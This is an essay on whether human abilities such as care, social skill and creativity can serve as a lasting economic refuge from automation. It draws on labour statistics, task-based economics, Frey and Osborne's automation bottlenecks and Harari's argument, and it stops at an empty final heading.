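# Human abilities that machines lack as an economic refuge: the claim and the evidence

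## What it means to call human abilities an economic refuge

Many people expect that workers who lose their jobs to machines will find other paid work doing things that only humans can do, such as caring for the sick, teaching, craft and art. An economic refuge is work that displaced people can move into and earn a living from because machines do not take it over. The expectation rests partly on experience, since people have long feared that machinery would cause mass unemployment, but so far new occupations have appeared as old ones died out. But in *The rise of the useless class*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017) called it "just wishful thinking" to suppose that humans will always keep some ability that non-conscious algorithms cannot reach.

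Suppose that a general office clerk in the United States loses that job and retrains as a home care aide. In *General Office Clerks*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the clerk's occupation to lose 156,200 jobs between 2025 and 2035, about 6 per cent of the total, mainly because software now handles much of the typing, filing and phone answering. Home care aides bathe and dress people who are old, ill or disabled, cook for them and keep them company. The bureau's *Fastest growing occupations* projects an increase of 847,300 such jobs over the same decade, or 18 per cent. Neither job normally requires more than a high school diploma and a short period of training, so the move is realistic, and on these figures the clerk has found a refuge. But the median aide earned $35,800 in 2025, about a fifth less than the median clerk, who earned $45,010. Whether this example supports the claim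 that human abilities are an economic refuge depends on what people mean by the claim, and they mean several different things.

### Abilities, tasks and jobs

When people say what will protect them from machines, they usually name abilities that a person has, such as empathy, judgement or a steady hand. A job, however, is a bundle of tasks. *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, by the labour economist David Autor (2013), defines a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Autor distinguishes workers' capabilities from tasks because capabilities produce nothing until somebody applies them to a task. An employer can give a task to a different worker, a supplier abroad or a machine without changing the capabilities of the person who used to do it.

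A job can draw every day on a quality that only people have and still not be safe, because abilities, tasks and jobs fit together only loosely, as the clerk and the aide show. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* lists compassion, trustworthiness and physical stamina among the qualities an aide needs. Yet aides also plan clients' appointments and keep records, which is much the same work that software is taking over from clerks. The Bureau says clerks need courtesy and good communication, but automated phone systems are reducing the demand for them anyway. These systems have no courtesy, but they get calls answered by other means, and enough employers accept the result.

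Machines usually take over some of a job's tasks and leave the rest. Autor's example is the airport check-in desk, where machines now issue boarding passes and assign seats, and computers help the remaining agents find other flights for stranded passengers. Autor reports that in Germany between 1979 and 1999, most of the change in what workers did happened within occupations, and only a smaller part came from people moving between them. Some displaced workers may therefore find refuge in the same job, doing the tasks that machines have left them.

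Economists reason about tasks because their older models could not represent machines taking over particular pieces of work. Those models gave labour and machinery fixed and separate roles, so machines could only make workers more or less productive. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, start instead with the tasks needed to produce and sell a smartphone, such as design, making chips, batteries and screens, assembly, quality control, back-office work, marketing and transport. Craft workers could do the assembly, and so could less skilled workers, people working with computerised equipment, or robots. The choice depends on what each can do and what each costs. This approach distinguishes two kinds of technical change that people often confuse. Automation moves existing tasks from people to machines, while other innovations create new tasks for people, as computer-assisted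 design did.

A producer, whether a person or a machine, has an absolute advantage in a task if it can produce more than another producer with the same resources. Calculators have long had an absolute advantage over bookkeepers at arithmetic. A producer has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other output than its rival does to perform the task. Somebody who is worse than the rival at everything can still have a comparative advantage in something, because the rival's time may be worth more elsewhere.

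Autor notes that Nissan used industrial robots extensively in its Japanese car plants but far more sparingly in India, where wages were about a tenth as high. The robots would have worked about equally well in both countries. Indian assembly workers kept tasks such as fitting car parts because their labor was cheap, not because only humans could do them.

Judging how workers fare as a group also requires looking at the labour share, which is the part of national income paid as wages rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, automation always lowers the labour share, while new tasks for people tend to raise it. Wages need not fall when the labour share does, since total income may grow fast enough to make up the difference. Wages can also fall for one group while they rise for the workforce as a whole.

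### Three forms of the claim

People who feel sure that a machine won't take an aide's job may have different reasons, and evidence against one reason may not weaken the others.

Some people who see human abilities as an economic refuge believe that machines cannot do certain work, such as care. They say no robot could lift a frail man out of the bath without hurting him, or notice from his manner that he is more confused than he was last week. This claim about capability can be modest (machines cannot do the work yet) or very ambitious (they never will). In *The Value of Consciousness and Free Will in a Technological Dystopia*, the legal scholar Allan McCay (2018) raises an ambitious version as a serious possibility. If conscious beings can weigh reasons in a way that no rule-following machine can, he argues, employers may go on paying for human judgement. Harari criticizes this form of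 the claim.

A machine that performs a task to the standard buyers expect refutes the claim that machines can't do that task, even if the machine is at first too expensive for anyone to use. The general claim that there will always be something only humans can do is much harder to refute, because its defender can give up chess, then translation, then diagnosis, and point each time to another ability. Machine successes would refute it only if they covered every ability. To make the claim testable, its defender has to name the ability beforehand and say what a machine would have to do to count as having it.

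Others grant that machines could do the work but hold that humans would still be worth employing, as Nissan's Indian workers were. The strongest version of the claim extends to a world where machines do every task better. It rests on comparative advantage: the machines would be busy with whatever they did best, so leaving people idle would be wasteful. Evidence against this claim would have to come from pay, not from a video of a robot giving someone a perfect bed bath. If machines could do all of an aide's tasks, and the most anybody would then offer a human aide fell below what a person needs to live on, the refuge would be gone, even though the aide might still have a comparative advantage in something.

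Others expect buyers, moral norms or the law to insist on a human being. A client may simply want a person in the room. A family may think it wrong to leave a dying parent to a machine. Legislators may require a human for some tasks, and many existing rules at least assume one. Some US states, for example, license home health aides, which can involve a background check and an exam. In these cases, neither capability nor cost directly decides whether a human does the work. If buyers know which provider is the machine, find it as good or cheaper, and choose it, that is evidence against a taste for human service. What people tell a survey beforehand is weaker evidence, because they give up nothing by stating a preference. A legal requirement ends when lawmakers repeal it, but it can lose most of its economic importance without repeal if one licensed person signs off on the work of a hundred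 machines.

Growth in the number of aides does not show that any of these reasons is correct. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Employment Projections* (2026), attributes the expected growth in care mainly to an ageing population and chronic disease. More people will need bathing, and for now people do the bathing, so the forecast would look much the same whether the reason was that robots cannot do it, that they cost too much or that clients would refuse them.

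### What "stable" can mean

People also disagree, often without noticing, about what a stable refuge would have to provide.

At its weakest, the claim that human abilities are an economic refuge means only that some human work survives. A single occupation that machines never took over would make this true, so it gives a displaced worker very little to rely on.

A stronger meaning is that the same abilities stay safe. This meaning matters to somebody choosing what to train for, and it can be false for decades while the weaker one, that there is some human work to go to, remains true. Clerical work is an example. Autor cites research on American manufacturing between 1850 and 1910, when machinery was replacing skilled artisans and clerical jobs were among those taking a growing share of employment. By the time he was writing, clerical occupations had been among the fastest-shrinking as a share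 of all jobs for three decades. There was human work to go to in both periods, but clerical work was not a permanent refuge.

The third meaning concerns whether enough people can find work there. A safe occupation may still be too small to serve as a refuge. The bureau expects employment of epidemiologists to grow by 18.7 per cent over the decade, slightly faster than that of home care aides, but this adds only 2,400 jobs. It expects care work to gain 847,300 jobs, more than the 752,100 it expects all office and administrative support work to lose.

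That comparison offers limited reassurance because the forecasters assume full employment in 2035, so their method cannot produce a general shortage of work. They also assume that technology will advance at about its historical pace, and warn that their methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if it advanced much faster. The projections are a fair guide to where jobs will be if past trends continue, but they are not evidence that there will be enough jobs if those trends change.

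Employment can shift between occupations more easily than individual workers can. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) covers the 37.1 million American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, where language models could help with the largest share of the work. It scores each occupation on its workers' savings, age, location and transferable skills. About 26.5 million of the exposed workers were in occupations with above-average capacity to cope with losing a job, including software developers and lawyers. Another 6.1 million were both highly exposed and badly placed to move to other work. Most of these 6.1 million had clerical or administrative jobs, with office clerks the largest single group, and 86 per cent were women. Manning and colleagues note that exposure is not a forecast of job loss, and an occupation's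 average hides wide variation among its workers. They also caution that their index draws on local episodes of job loss and may be less informative if AI affects many related occupations at once, which is when workers would most need a refuge.

Finally, a refuge may be stable in the sense that the work pays a living wage. Care work meets the test of survival and, on the bureau's figures, offers many jobs, but it pays badly. KFF's *Who Are Direct Care Workers* (2026), a study by a US health policy organisation, found that 72 per cent of home care workers earned less than $35,000 a year, partly because 42 per cent of them worked part-time. Among all direct care workers, including nursing home staff, 32 per cent had health insurance through Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, compared with 9 per cent of other workers. Epidemiologists had a median wage of $87,220, but there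 are hardly any openings for them.

The number of people who move into a refuge can affect wages there. Autor explains that when a machine takes over a group's tasks, the group's members crowd into work at which they are less productive, which lowers their pay. But the automated task also becomes cheaper, so firms use more of it, and demand rises for the human tasks that go with it. Either effect can be larger, though Autor thinks a fall in the displaced group's real wage is "possible—perhaps even likely" in realistic cases. The newcomers can also lower the pay of people who were already doing the work.

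Acemoglu and colleagues estimated the size of such losses by comparing 500 groups of American workers, sorted by education, age, sex, race and place of birth, between 1980 and 2016. Where automation took 10 per cent of a group's tasks, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to those of other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2 per cent. These are relative losses, so a group could fall behind others and still earn more than before. For the clerk, they mean that an aide's 2025 wage of $35,800 is an uncertain guide to future pay, because most of the office workers in the bureau's forecast had not yet lost their jobs and started looking for new ones.

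## Where the line between human and machine work was drawn, and how it moved

For more than two centuries people have tried to say which human abilities machines would not match, and their answers have changed with each new kind of machine. A clerk who retrains as a care aide is relying on the latest answer, so it matters how well the earlier ones held up.

### From the farm to the office

About 40 per cent of American workers worked on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2 per cent do today. Farm machinery replaced muscle but not judgement, so somebody still had to steer it, plan the season and keep the accounts. People could reasonably conclude that machines would take over physical work and leave them the mental work. That conclusion served people leaving farms in the early twentieth century well enough, since offices were hiring.

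Craftsmen had relied instead on manual skill that took years to learn. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne give an example of how little it protected them. In one workshop, two men with hammers, axes and chisels spent 118 hours of labour making a plough. A mechanised factory put 52 workers on 97 separate tasks, 72 of them assisted by steam power, and needed 3.75 hours. The owners had split the work into steps so simple that a machine, or a worker with little training, could do each one, though no machine in the factory could make a plough as the two men did.

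Mental work remained a refuge for longer. Growing firms needed more managers and clerks. Typewriters and calculating machines, which reached offices early in the twentieth century, made paperwork cheaper and increased the demand for people to do it. But American high schools turned out educated workers faster than the demand for them grew, and clerks' pay advantage over production workers fell sharply.

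Electronic computers then displaced office skills, as factories had displaced craft skills. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who warned in 1965 that new technology threatened office workers' "sorting, filing, checking, calculating" skills. Heilbroner was right about those skills. Autor cites an estimate that the real cost of a standard set of computations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, with most of the decline since 1980. Computers took over much of the work of bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators, and word processors replaced copy typists. Heilbroner also expected human labour as a whole to become redundant, but over the next five decades it did not.

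### Rules that nobody can write down

If machines could now handle symbols as well as force, the line between body and mind no longer separated human work from machine work. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) drew a new line in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line and adding up a column of figures are both routine in this sense. They called all other tasks non-routine, including some that most adults do without much thought, such as driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque.

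They took the reason from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Nobody becomes a good driver by studying the theory of the motorcar. Know-how that people use but cannot state as rules is called tacit knowledge. Autor later used the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the observation that our tacit knowledge often exceeds what we can explain.

The argument was strong. A programmer has to tell a computer what to do in every situation that may arise, and so has to know the rules first. For many everyday skills, nobody knows them. Spending more doesn't help much, because the experts a programmer consults can't state the rules either. Faster computers don't help, since they only follow the same incomplete instructions more quickly.

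Autor and colleagues also had a reason to expect the protected workers to prosper. In their model the economy's output, Q, depends on routine and non-routine work:

Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R is the routine work that people do, C is the routine work that computers do, and N is non-routine work, which only people can do. β, between 0 and 1, sets how much non-routine work matters. The model adds R and C together because it treats computers as perfect substitutes for people in routine work. As computers become cheaper, firms buy more of them, and the wage for a unit of routine work has to fall to the price of a computer that could do it. But N multiplies the routine total, so each hour of non-routine work becomes more valuable as that total grows. Suppose β is one half, non-routine work stays the same and total routine work quadruples. A unit of routine work then earns half as much, and a unit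 of non-routine work earns twice as much. For example, a lawyer whose computer can search every precedent gives better advice and can charge more for it.

Workers in this model differ in how good they are at each kind of task, and they move to wherever they earn most. Non-routine work is a full economic refuge for them, and it pays better as machines improve, at least until too many displaced workers move into it.

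Data on American jobs fitted the model. Autor and colleagues tracked the tasks in those jobs from 1960 to 1998, using the government's descriptions of occupations. From the 1970s people did less routine work and more non-routine analysis and communication, and the change was concentrated in industries that were adopting computers quickly. In the 1960s, before most firms had computers, the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The model could account for about 60 per cent of the estimated rise in relative demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

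People without a degree also found non-routine work, but much of it paid badly. Frey and Osborne cite research showing that service occupations' share of American working hours grew by 30 per cent between 1980 and 2005, as workers moved out of routine, middle-paid jobs. Employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrank in the middle. Cleaning a hotel room or serving a meal requires a good deal of tacit knowledge, as do the jobs of managers and doctors.

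### What people find easy

In 1988 the robotics researcher Hans Moravec made an observation that points to much the same jobs. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but that giving them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement was difficult or impossible. Moravec explained this by evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and these skills feel effortless because so much machinery in the brain supports them. Abstract reasoning is recent, so it feels hard to us but is not necessarily hard to build. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but software did not match people at marking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Applied to jobs, Moravec's paradox implies that accountants would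 lose work before gardeners.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that it is good advice. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in his newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he points out that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as telling how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Researchers find these uninteresting and talk about the tasks where people and machines differ, and among those, the tasks that are easier for people are necessarily harder for machines. Narayanan also notes that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012 and people stopped mentioning it. He regards robots' clumsiness as the same kind of false comfort.

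In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), the economist David Deming made the corresponding case for social skill. He reasoned that reading other people and reacting to them rests on tacit knowledge, so programmers could not write rules for it. He also argued that social skill makes teamwork more productive. Colleagues are good at different things and gain by swapping tasks, but swapping takes time and causes misunderstandings, and social skill reduces these losses. Work that varies from day to day offers more chances to swap, so social skill should be worth more as routine work disappears.

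Between 1980 and 2012, the share of American jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by 11.8 percentage points. The share of jobs heavy in mathematics but light on social contact, including many in science and engineering, shrank by 3.3 points. Managers, teachers, nurses and therapists were among the fastest-growing professional jobs after 2000. Deming also compared people aged 25 to 33 who had started work in the mid-1980s with others who had started in the mid-2000s, and found that social skill predicted pay and full-time work better in the later group. He found that trade, offshoring and the growth of services explain only part of this pattern.

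Deming's work is hard to fault as evidence of what employers wanted in those years. It could not show that machines would remain bad at conversation, and he was careful to write that social interaction had resisted automation "at least so far".

### Three engineering bottlenecks

By the time Deming published, one line had already started to move. In 2012 a team at Google trained a neural network that learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos without being told what a cat was. Engineers had begun to collect examples instead of writing rules. To build a translator, for instance, they could take United Nations documents that human experts had translated into six languages, have a program produce its own versions, measure how far these were from the experts' and adjust the program. This required many examples and a way to score the results, but nobody had to explain how a translator thinks.

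Frey and Osborne saw that this meant work was no longer protected just because it was non-routine. They kept the structure of the 2003 model but left fewer tasks to humans. With enough data, they argued, computers could already do almost anything that didn't require one of three abilities machines lacked. They called these abilities engineering bottlenecks, and jobs that relied on them were protected. Robots were poor at perception and manipulation, especially in cluttered places and with irregular objects. Computers lacked creative intelligence, chiefly because people cannot state what they value in a joke or a painting clearly enough for a program to aim for it. Computers also lacked the social intelligence needed for negotiation, persuasion and care.

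To estimate how many jobs the bottlenecks protected, the two held a workshop with machine-learning researchers and picked 70 occupations they felt confident about. They marked each one 1 if computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. They then took nine ratings from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Three concerned dexterity and cramped workplaces, two originality and the fine arts, and four social skills such as persuasion and caring for others. On the scale for manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is near the bottom and open-heart surgery near the top. A statistical program learned how the ratings related to the marks and then estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations.

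About 47 per cent of American jobs fell in the high-risk group, with a probability above 0.7. Another 19 per cent were at medium risk and 33 per cent at low risk. Office workers, drivers and factory workers made up much of the high-risk group, along with many people in sales and services.

Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the marks on the rest, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. It scored almost 0.9 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the marks were consistent with the ratings. The test could not show whether the marks were correct, because the researchers had supplied them and nobody could yet check them against what happened. The 47 per cent is an estimate of the share of jobs that technology might be able to do in "perhaps a decade or two". It is not a forecast of how many jobs would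 disappear, and it leaves out whether automating a job would be profitable and what new work might follow.

### What they kept and what they gave up

Ten years later, with GPT-4 on sale, Frey and Osborne revisited their three bottlenecks in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. They concluded that all three still held, but their discussion of each shows that two had become much smaller.

| Bottleneck in 2013 | Still protected in 2023 | Given up by 2023 | Result |
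|---|---|---|---|
| Social intelligence | Meeting in person, long-standing relationships | Many dealings at a distance, especially one-off transactions | Narrowed |
| Creative intelligence | Conceptual leaps, such as a new form of art | Recombining existing ideas and styles | Narrowed |
| Perception and manipulation | Unstructured places, and work where mistakes are dangerous | Some perception tasks, mostly in controlled settings | Largely kept |

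Of the bottlenecks to automation that Frey and Osborne had identified, social intelligence weakened the most. In 2013 they considered negotiation and persuasion safe partly because chatbots were so bad. Even a program that fooled a third of its judges in 2012 did so by posing as a boy with poor English. In 2023 their rule of thumb was that if people can do a task remotely, machines may be able to do it too. They still saw an advantage for people in face-to-face work. They cited research in which some doctors were much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, an ability that trust between people probably helps. They also described how Amazon gave its leading brands a human account manager and used AI to negotiate smaller contracts.

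In 2013, Frey and Osborne stated clearly what would prove them wrong about creativity. They wrote that a computer could make a subtle joke if it had a store of knowledge comparable to a person's and some way of measuring how good its jokes were. By 2023 they accepted that computers had both, so they moved the line to ideas that are not combinations of anything already in the data. They thought a program might write another Batman film but not *The Seventh Seal*, and that nobody could have prompted it to come up with Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he exhibited as art.

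They made fewer concessions about the physical bottleneck, but their reasons for keeping it had partly changed. In 2013 they had stressed that robots could not see or grasp well enough. In 2023 they put more weight on the harm errors can do, since a fatal crash, unlike a bad paragraph, cannot be undone.

Frey and Osborne (2023) expected these smaller areas to remain human work because they expected AI progress to slow. In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, they argued that developers had already used a large part of the internet as training data, that many engineers expected chips to stop improving at the old pace around 2025, and that energy was expensive. They qualified the forecast with the words "in the absence of a major breakthrough". Models have since improved far beyond GPT-4, so the reasons for the forecast have not held up well.

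In 2013 Frey and Osborne rated journalists, software engineers, art directors and architects as at low risk of automation. In their 2023 reappraisal they still expected such people to have jobs, but with more competitors, because AI helped beginners more than experts. They compared this with Uber, which arrived after satellite navigation had let many more people drive a taxi without knowing a city's streets. The number of jobs did not fall, but when Uber entered a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by 10 per cent. People who seek refuge in an occupation that machines cannot take over can therefore still earn less, because their skills are no longer scarce.

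### Driving, diagnosis and chess

Driving is the clearest example of how the line moved. It was on the 2003 list of non-routine tasks, and in 2004 Levy and Murnane used it to explain why people still mattered. They wrote that so many factors affect a left turn across oncoming traffic that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a driver follows. Six years later, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

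Developers of driverless cars, including Google's engineers, had not discovered the rules behind human driving. They recorded what drivers did in huge numbers of situations and trained software to predict what a person would do next. They also gave the car things no driver has, such as a detailed three-dimensional map of the road network and sensors that cover the front and rear at once. Snow had seemed a serious obstacle because it changes how a road looks. One solution was to store records from the last snowfall and compare the car's surroundings with them.

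The prototype did not put any drivers out of work. In 2023 Frey and Osborne reported that driverless vehicles still worked mostly in harbours, mines and warehouses, although companies were testing robotaxis on streets from San Francisco to Shenzhen. By February 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. Narayanan judges that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers. Levy and Murnane's left-turn example was therefore a poor guide to what engineers could do within a few years, but a fair guide to the labour market for well over a decade. A taxi driver who was 50 in 2004 could have relied on it until retirement, but one who was 20 could not.

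Medical diagnosis was also classed as non-routine, and the first claim that machines could take it over was premature. In 2013 Frey and Osborne pointed to IBM's Watson, which cancer specialists in New York were using to suggest treatments. Its developers had given it 600,000 reports of medical evidence and 1.5 million patient records. Narayanan now lists Watson among the systems that excelled in demonstrations and failed in real settings. Systems that learned from examples did better than Watson on narrower problems. In 2017 Andre Esteva and colleagues at Stanford University trained a neural network on almost 130,000 images of skin conditions, and it matched 21 dermatologists at telling cancers from harmless growths. Diagnosis is only one of a doctor's tasks, though, and doctors may also need to persuade patients to take their medicine.

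Chess raised a different hope, that a person and a machine together would always beat a machine alone. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted games in which each player could consult a computer. For some years a human with a computer was stronger than the best computer, and optimists took this as a model for the whole labour market. That advantage lasted about two decades at most, and it is no longer clear that a human adds anything to the team. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself for a day and then beat the strongest existing program over a hundred games without losing one.

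People are useful partners to AI as long as it makes mistakes they can spot, and such mistakes tend to become rarer, though not always steadily. In 2023 an amateur beat a powerful program at the board game Go, seven years after a machine had defeated one of the world's best players. The amateur used tactics that had not come up in the program's training and that a computer had helped to find.

The longest-lasting line in this record is the one around physical work in untidy places. Moravec described it in 1988, Frey and Osborne included it in 2013, and Autor gave organising a closet as an example of a hard task in 2014. When Frey and Osborne revised their bottlenecks in 2023, they changed this one least. Private homes are full of irregular objects and were not planned for robots, and a robot that drops something has to detect the mistake and correct it. This difficulty helps protect the jobs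 of home care aides, who do much of their work in other people's bathrooms. Elsewhere, though, engineers have got round it by changing the place instead of improving the robot. Warehouse operators put bar-code stickers on the floor to help robots locate themselves, and builders moved some construction work into factories.

### Why the lines failed

Each line reflected how the machines of its day worked. In 2003 computers did need explicit rules, and Autor and colleagues wrote that this was a binding constraint "at present". In a footnote they mentioned neural networks, which had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Their account of computers was accurate, but many readers mistook it for an account of what only people can do.

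The economist Daniel Susskind has put the objection most directly. Polanyi's paradox, that people cannot explain how they do certain things, is a barrier to machines only if they have to do those things the human way. Susskind argues that machines reach the same results by other means, as the chess programs and the skin-cancer network did, and that economists should therefore stop drawing fixed boundaries. He uses the term task encroachment for the gradual spread of machines, with no fixed limit, into tasks that people used to do.

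In another footnote, Autor and colleagues call it a fallacy to suppose that a computer must reproduce everything a worker does. Cash machines cannot check a signature or make conversation, but they replaced much of what bank tellers did. Frey and Osborne make the same point about lamplighters. Electric lamps replaced them without any robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamp-post. At first each post had a switch that children could work on their way to school, and later a single substation controlled whole streets. Someone who studied the lamplighter's tasks one by one would have wrongly concluded that the job was safe.

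One reply to Susskind is that the failure of several boundaries does not prove that none exists, and some proposed limits concern learning itself rather than how a particular program works. A system that learns from examples needs a measure of success, and Frey and Osborne ask what a machine should aim for when the goal is something entirely new. Narayanan raises a related difficulty about law, where nobody can instantly score millions of arguments the way a computer can score games of chess. These are better reasons to expect a lasting boundary than the need for explicit rules was. But they too describe one method of building machines, and anyone who relies on them is assuming that engineers will not find another.

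### Where the displaced workers went

One lesson people draw from this history is that machines have eventually made inroads into every ability that somebody named as safe. This is broadly true of the abilities discussed here, even physical ones, since machines now do some of the work in warehouses and on the roads. But machines can take over some of a job's tasks and still fall well short of replacing the people who do it, as with doctors. The time between someone naming an ability as safe and machines starting to acquire it has also varied widely, from six years for a driverless prototype to several decades for clerical work.

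The other lesson is that displaced workers as a group have found new work. Autor notes that American unemployment rose and fell with the business cycle through the twentieth century but did not increase over the long term, and that the share of people in work rose as women took paid jobs. In a 2014 poll of leading American economists, 88 per cent agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. Autor, who sat on the panel, was more surprised that 43 per cent also agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason why typical wages had stagnated over the previous decade.

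Early in the twentieth century, running a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the American network, city by city. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used the differences in timing to estimate how this affected women's employment. Later generations of young women were no less likely to have a job, because growth in clerical and service work made up for the lost switchboard jobs. But a decade after the change, the women who had been operators were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations, or to have left paid work entirely, than they would otherwise have been.

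So the economy adjusted mainly through new entrants taking other work, and the women who had already learned the job bore much of the loss. Something similar may have happened on a larger scale in Britain's Industrial Revolution, though historians disagree. Frey and Osborne cite one estimate that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, and another that average working-class living standards rose by less than 15 per cent over the century to 1870. By a third estimate, real wages stagnated for the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew.

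Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller used decades of US Census Bureau job titles to estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had not existed in 1940. Between 1940 and 1980 most of the new titles were in middle-paid factory and clerical work. After 1980 they were mainly in well-paid professional work and, to a lesser extent, in badly paid services. New titles tended to appear where inventions helped people produce more or where demand for an occupation's output was growing. They appeared more slowly where inventions replaced people.

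This is a better explanation than the idea that people hold some permanent ability in reserve. People who left farms in 1900 did not move into jobs that only humans could ever do. Many moved into factory and office jobs that machines later took over. These jobs were a refuge because machines could not yet do them, or could not do them cheaply, and because people in a richer country wanted more of what the jobs produced. The two lessons are therefore compatible. Individual abilities proved unreliable, but work in general survived because each kind of machine covered only part of what people could do, and new tasks kept appearing in the remainder.

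Past employment figures show that the creation of new tasks kept pace when each machine could do only a narrow range of work. They are weak evidence that it will keep pace when machines can learn a new task as fast as people can, because the machines that replace workers could also take the new jobs. When somebody invented a new job in 1950, a person had to fill it, because no machine could learn it from examples. Frey and Osborne describe the history of work as a race between technologies that replace people and technologies that create tasks for them, and add that no economic law guarantees the new tasks.

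## Whether anything in principle puts some abilities beyond machines

The lines economists drew between human and machine work moved because they were based on the machines of their day. A limit in principle would follow from what minds and machines are, so it would hold whatever engineers built next, and people could plan a career around it. Harari thinks there is no such limit, but David Hodgson, an Australian judge who also wrote philosophy, thought he had found one.

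### Harari's three steps

In *Homo Deus*, Harari begins his case by claiming that organisms are algorithms, which he defines as methodical sets of steps for making calculations, solving problems and reaching decisions. A vending machine follows one when it makes coffee, using gears and electric circuits. In Harari's view, people follow far more complicated algorithms, which work through sensations, emotions and thoughts, and natural selection shaped these algorithms over millions of years.

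The second step is that a calculation does not depend on what the calculator is made of. Two beads plus two beads make four on a wooden, iron or plastic abacus.

Harari concludes from these two steps that there is no reason to think organic algorithms can do things that non-organic ones will never match or surpass. He applies this even to art, which many people expect to be the last refuge. If artists are organic algorithms that recognise mathematical patterns, he sees no reason why non-organic ones could not master art too.

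Harari also claims that intelligence is separating from consciousness. Being conscious means having experiences, such as the pain of a scraped knee. For most of history, only conscious beings could drive a cart or diagnose an illness, so nobody needed to ask whether employers were paying for intelligence or consciousness. Harari thinks computers have become vastly more intelligent since the 1950s but no more conscious. If employers only ever needed intelligence, consciousness gives workers no economic advantage over machines.

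### Whether organisms are algorithms

Harari calls his three steps "the current scientific answer", but the first, that organisms are algorithms, is an assumption. As McCay points out, Harari says the idea is becoming a dogma, and at the end of the book he asks readers, "are organisms really just algorithms?" He accepts that if they are not, computers might still excel in other fields but could not understand people or direct their lives.

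Economists who reason this way tend to be more open about this. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, write that many predictions about the end of labour rest on the premise that the brain is essentially a computing device that turns inputs into outputs. In their slides for a 2023 webinar, they list this premise under the heading "Assumptions" and extend it to creativity and social and emotional intelligence.

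The word "algorithm" covers two ideas here: that the brain itself works through a series of steps, as a computer does, and that a computer could produce behaviour as good as a person's, however the brain works. The second can be true without the first, just as astronomers can calculate a planet's orbit although the planet calculates nothing. Harari's conclusion about jobs needs only the second idea, which is much easier to defend.

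The mathematician Alan Turing argued against such a limit long before Harari wrote. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), he took up the objection that the nervous system is not a digital machine. Digital computers move between definite states, while nerve impulses vary continuously, and a small error in measuring one may make a large difference to what follows. Turing replied by comparing a digital computer with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works continuously. If somebody asked both for the value of pi, the computer could not predict the analyser's exact answer. But it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, picking 3.14 most often, and a questioner would struggle to tell the two machines apart. In the same way, a machine could replace a translator by writing sentences that are as good, even if it could not predict the translator's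 exact words.

Some critics reject Harari's first step on religious grounds. In Mind Matters' *Harari, Humans, Algorithms, and AI* (2026), a Christian theologian accepts that Harari's predictions follow from his assumptions, but holds that God made people in his own image and gave them a creativity that computers will never have. Readers who share that belief have a reason to reject the first step, but the belief doesn't help them choose an occupation, because the theologian offers no way to tell genuine creativity from a machine's output without already knowing which is which.

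Harari also argues from the narrowness of modern jobs, and this argument holds even if a person is far more than an algorithm. Ancient hunter-gatherers had to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track mammoths and dress wounds, so a robot hunter-gatherer would be immensely hard to build. A taxi driver or a cardiologist does much narrower work. Harari estimates, with a rhetorical figure, that 99 per cent of human qualities are redundant for most modern jobs, so a machine only has to be better at the few that a job uses.

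A machine also does not have to work the way a person does, Susskind (2026) argues in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*. Susskind calls the early AI researchers who tried to copy human thinking purists, and the builders of Deep Blue pragmatists. Deep Blue calculated 330 million moves a second, while Kasparov could consider at most about 110 in a turn. Whether brains are algorithms therefore matters less to workers than it seems to. Belkin (2026), in *Lena, or the road not taken*, notes that science fiction writers imagined uploaded human brains writing reports and translating. AI systems now do that work, though nobody has uploaded a brain.

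### What the abacus leaves out

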